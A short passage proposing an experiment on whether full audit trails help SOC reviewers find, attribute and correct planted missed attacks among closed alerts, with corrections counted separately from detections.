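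In such a study, researchers could plant missed attacks among the closed alerts of several SOCs. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would receive the full audit trail, and the other half an ordinary closing note. The researchers would count how often each group found the decision that led to the miss, identified who was responsible for it and obtained a correction. They would need to count corrections separately, because a trail might help reviewers find errors that their organisations then fail to correct.
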